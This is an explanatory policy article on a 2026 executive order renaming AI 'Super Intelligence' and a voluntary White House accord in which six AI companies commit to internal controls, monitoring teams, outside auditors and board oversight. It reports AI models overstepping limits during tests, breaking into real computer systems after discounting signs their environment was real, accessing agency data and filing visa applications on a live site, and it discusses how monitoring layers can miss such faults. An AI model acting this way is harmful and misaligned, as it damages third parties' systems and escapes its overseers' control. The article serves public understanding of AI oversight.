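On 29 September 2026, while Congress was still debating how far to keep Chinese models out of government, Trump signed an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" (SI). This was the second change to the federal vocabulary for AI, after officials changed the words for its risks in 2025. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a separate accord with the White House the same day on controlling their most advanced models. The order doesn't change the risk vocabulary, so the return of "safety" to White House statements has more to do with the accord.

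### What the order requires of agencies

Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Agencies must comply to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Existing regulations, contracts, grants and other documents keep the old terms until someone changes them.

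An agency that uses a model to recommend decisions on benefit claims must still follow OMB's 2025 rules for "high-impact AI", because OMB issued them before the order. If the agency writes a new web page about the same model, it should call the model SI.

The order gives SI the legal definition that AI already had in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. A bank's program for spotting suspicious card payments fits that definition. Researchers, however, have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A federal official who wants to warn about such a system now needs another name for it, because the usual one also covers the bank's program.

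The definition may still change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition of SI for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the 2020 act, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That period ended on 28 November. Only Congress can change the act, so Kratsios's draft has no legal effect by itself.

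Trump's reasons for the new name had little to do with risk. He had told the United Nations the week before that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and the White House fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), argues that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. He also asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and Stanciuc noted that the order cites no other consultation. Lutnick's argument for removing "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name in 2025, though disputable, was about what the government should do. He argued that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

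### How far the new term has spread

NIST changed its topic page within a day of the order. In the agency's alphabetical list of topics, the subject now comes between "Standards" and "Transportation". On the page, NIST describes its SI work as research and development, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and best practices, without using the words "safety" or "security".

The AI testing center also got its third name in three years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so the "AI" in its abbreviation now stands for "Advancing Innovation". The name still includes "standards" and "innovation", the two words Lutnick chose in 2025, and still omits "safety". The center must still search foreign models for backdoors, so the priorities of 2025 seem to have changed little.

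Obernolte's bill would put "AI" back into the center's name. Trump's order could not prevent that, because it does not apply to names in statutes.

Several guidance documents that NIST released in October and November have "SI" or "Super Intelligence" in their titles, but the agency's older documents, including the AI Risk Management Framework, mostly keep their names.

Mixed terms could cause trouble outside the government. Wiley warned that federal language may drift from the terms used in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also expected the terminology to be a challenge for the people who run those programs, though she noted that legal definitions are unchanged "for now". Texas's 2025 law, for example, protects some companies that follow NIST's generative AI profile. If NIST puts "SI" in the next version's title,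 a court would probably treat it as the same document, but a careful company would want its lawyers to confirm that.

In October Trump went further and pledged to remove "artificial intelligence" from relevant documents. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026), he did not say whether this would apply outside the federal government. He would need authority other than an executive order to make a company or a state change its wording.

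### The break-ins before the accord

The accord followed a summer in which AI models had broken into real computer systems. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into such systems during tests of their hacking skills. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. In September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education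 Department website. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, public attention to AI risk surged that month after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction.

The security language of 2025 does not describe these incidents well. In the tests Anthropic described, the testers wanted the models to hack only inside a simulation, and no adversary directed the models at the outside systems. An error and a model's poor judgment caused the harm, which makes it a safety problem, although the owners of the systems would still have called it a security breach.

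It is hard to prove that the break-ins caused the accord, but the timing suggests a connection. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the signers, spoke at the White House of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. His reason also suggests a connection, because a model that attacks a stranger's network during a test is not working as intended.

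### The four layers

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (SpaceX's AI business) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Microsoft, one of the five developers that have testing agreements with the center, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed but have no such agreements.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has four layers:

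1. The company sets controls for its frontier models.
2. A team inside the company monitors whether the controls work.
3. Independent auditors from outside the company check as well.
4. The company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

Companies already use a similar structure for their accounts, where managers keep the books, internal staff check them, an outside firm audits them and a board committee reads the audit. In a test like Anthropic's, the first layer might be a rule that the test computer has no internet connection. The internal team would try to reach an outside website from that computer before each test. The auditor would examine how often the team did this and whether its method could fail, and the board could order the company to stop testing until it fixed a problem. In Anthropic's case the first layer failed, so the second would have had the best chance of preventing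 the break-ins. An auditor or a board would probably have learned of them afterward.

How much the extra layers help depends on whether they are independent of one another. Suppose the connection is wrongly left on in one test out of 50, the internal team notices the mistake 80% of the time, and the auditor notices half of what the team misses. The chance that a test goes ahead with the fault is then:

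0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one test in 500

That is ten times better than the rule alone, but only if the auditor checks the computer. If the auditor only reads the team's notes, a mistake in the notes will get past both, and the figure goes back to one in 250.

The four layers specify who should check a model but not which dangers to check for. A company could use them to look for help with weapons, weaknesses that a hijacker could exploit, or a tendency to act against its developers' intent. The government dropped the last of these from the center's list of tests in 2025. Zuckerberg's phrase about technology that works as intended would cover it, but the layers do not single it out, so a company could use all four to check only for outside attackers.

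### The task force and its deadlines

The accord came without dates. An administration task force called the Super Intelligence Force follows it up, and Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the group had formally adopted its charter. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments, which correspond to the four layers as follows:

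| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | No further step |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | No further step, and no date for finishing an audit |
| Board | No step yet | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

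The order of these steps limits what they can achieve by the end of January. Each company is supposed to hire its auditor a month before its standards are due. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day they are due, so its first meeting may establish little more than that the standards exist. The companies only "aim" to hold that meeting. Because the standards are internal, they may differ across the six companies, and an auditor can confirm that a company meets its own standards without showing that they are high enough.

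Still, the dates improve on September, because an outsider can now check on 1 January whether a company has announced a roadmap. The other steps are harder to verify unless the companies choose to publish the auditor's name and findings.

### "Safety" as a company duty

In June 2025 the Commerce Department used "safety" only when it mentioned the institute's old name. In December 2026 the White House announced that companies would "monitor model safety". The word had returned to official language without "responsible AI", "fairness" or the other terms that NIST had removed from its consortium's work. Its meaning was narrower than in 2023, when Biden's order on safe AI also dealt with discrimination and consumer protection.

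The two announcements also differ in who does the checking. Lutnick gave the job to a federal office and named examples of the dangers it should test for. Under the accord, the companies check their own models and pay the outside auditors, and the December deadlines don't mention any particular danger. On paper, the government has kept a narrower and more precisely described task than the companies have.

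The government's own work is still mostly about security. Trump's June order on covered frontier models is titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), and its section on new models is called "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". Six days before the accord, according to Wiley, Kratsios told the UN Security Council about American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and giving police tools against harmful uses of SI. The phrase "harmful uses" covers what people do with a model, but not what a model does unprompted. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force.

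One important exception is the guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October, within weeks of the accord, on dealing with AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. This is federal safety work, although the agencies called the subject "control". But the guidance is also voluntary. Safety therefore came back mainly as something the White House expects of companies, with some technical help from federal agencies and no new federal safety test.

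The distinction would matter in a case like the 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a live government website. Under the accord, a company's own team should look for such behavior before anyone else encounters it. If the team misses the behavior or doesn't report it, no federal tester is clearly required to look for it.

### Critics and defenders of a voluntary pact

The accord is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called it "nonbinding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

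Critics have a good case that monitoring is weak. The task force can ask companies about their progress, but the published commitments include no federal inspections, duty to hand over audit reports or penalty for missing a deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client. The clearinghouse that Siegel Singh and Garcia proposed in September was meant to avoid this problem by assigning auditors to companies.

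The White House's case rests partly on a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, an approach Vice President Vance praised at the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). This fits his warning in Paris that large companies can turn safety rules against small rivals. The accord avoids that danger because it puts no duty on small developers. A voluntary pact is also quick. The companies agreed to their first deadlines 65 days after signing, and Congress would have struggled to pass a law in that time. The center, with its small budget, could not have audited six companies itself.

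Companies may also face pressure to keep these promises, even though they are voluntary. They saw in June that the Commerce Department could push a product off the market with a letter, so they have reason to keep the White House satisfied. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, which could let regulators act against a company that publicly promises an audit and never has one. Both forms of pressure depend on officials choosing to act, and officials could use the first to punish a company they dislike as easily as a careless one.

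Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Defenders can therefore present it as a trial in which companies learn which controls work before Congress writes them into law. Congress would learn from this trial only if it saw the auditors' findings, including the failures, and the companies have not promised to share those findings.
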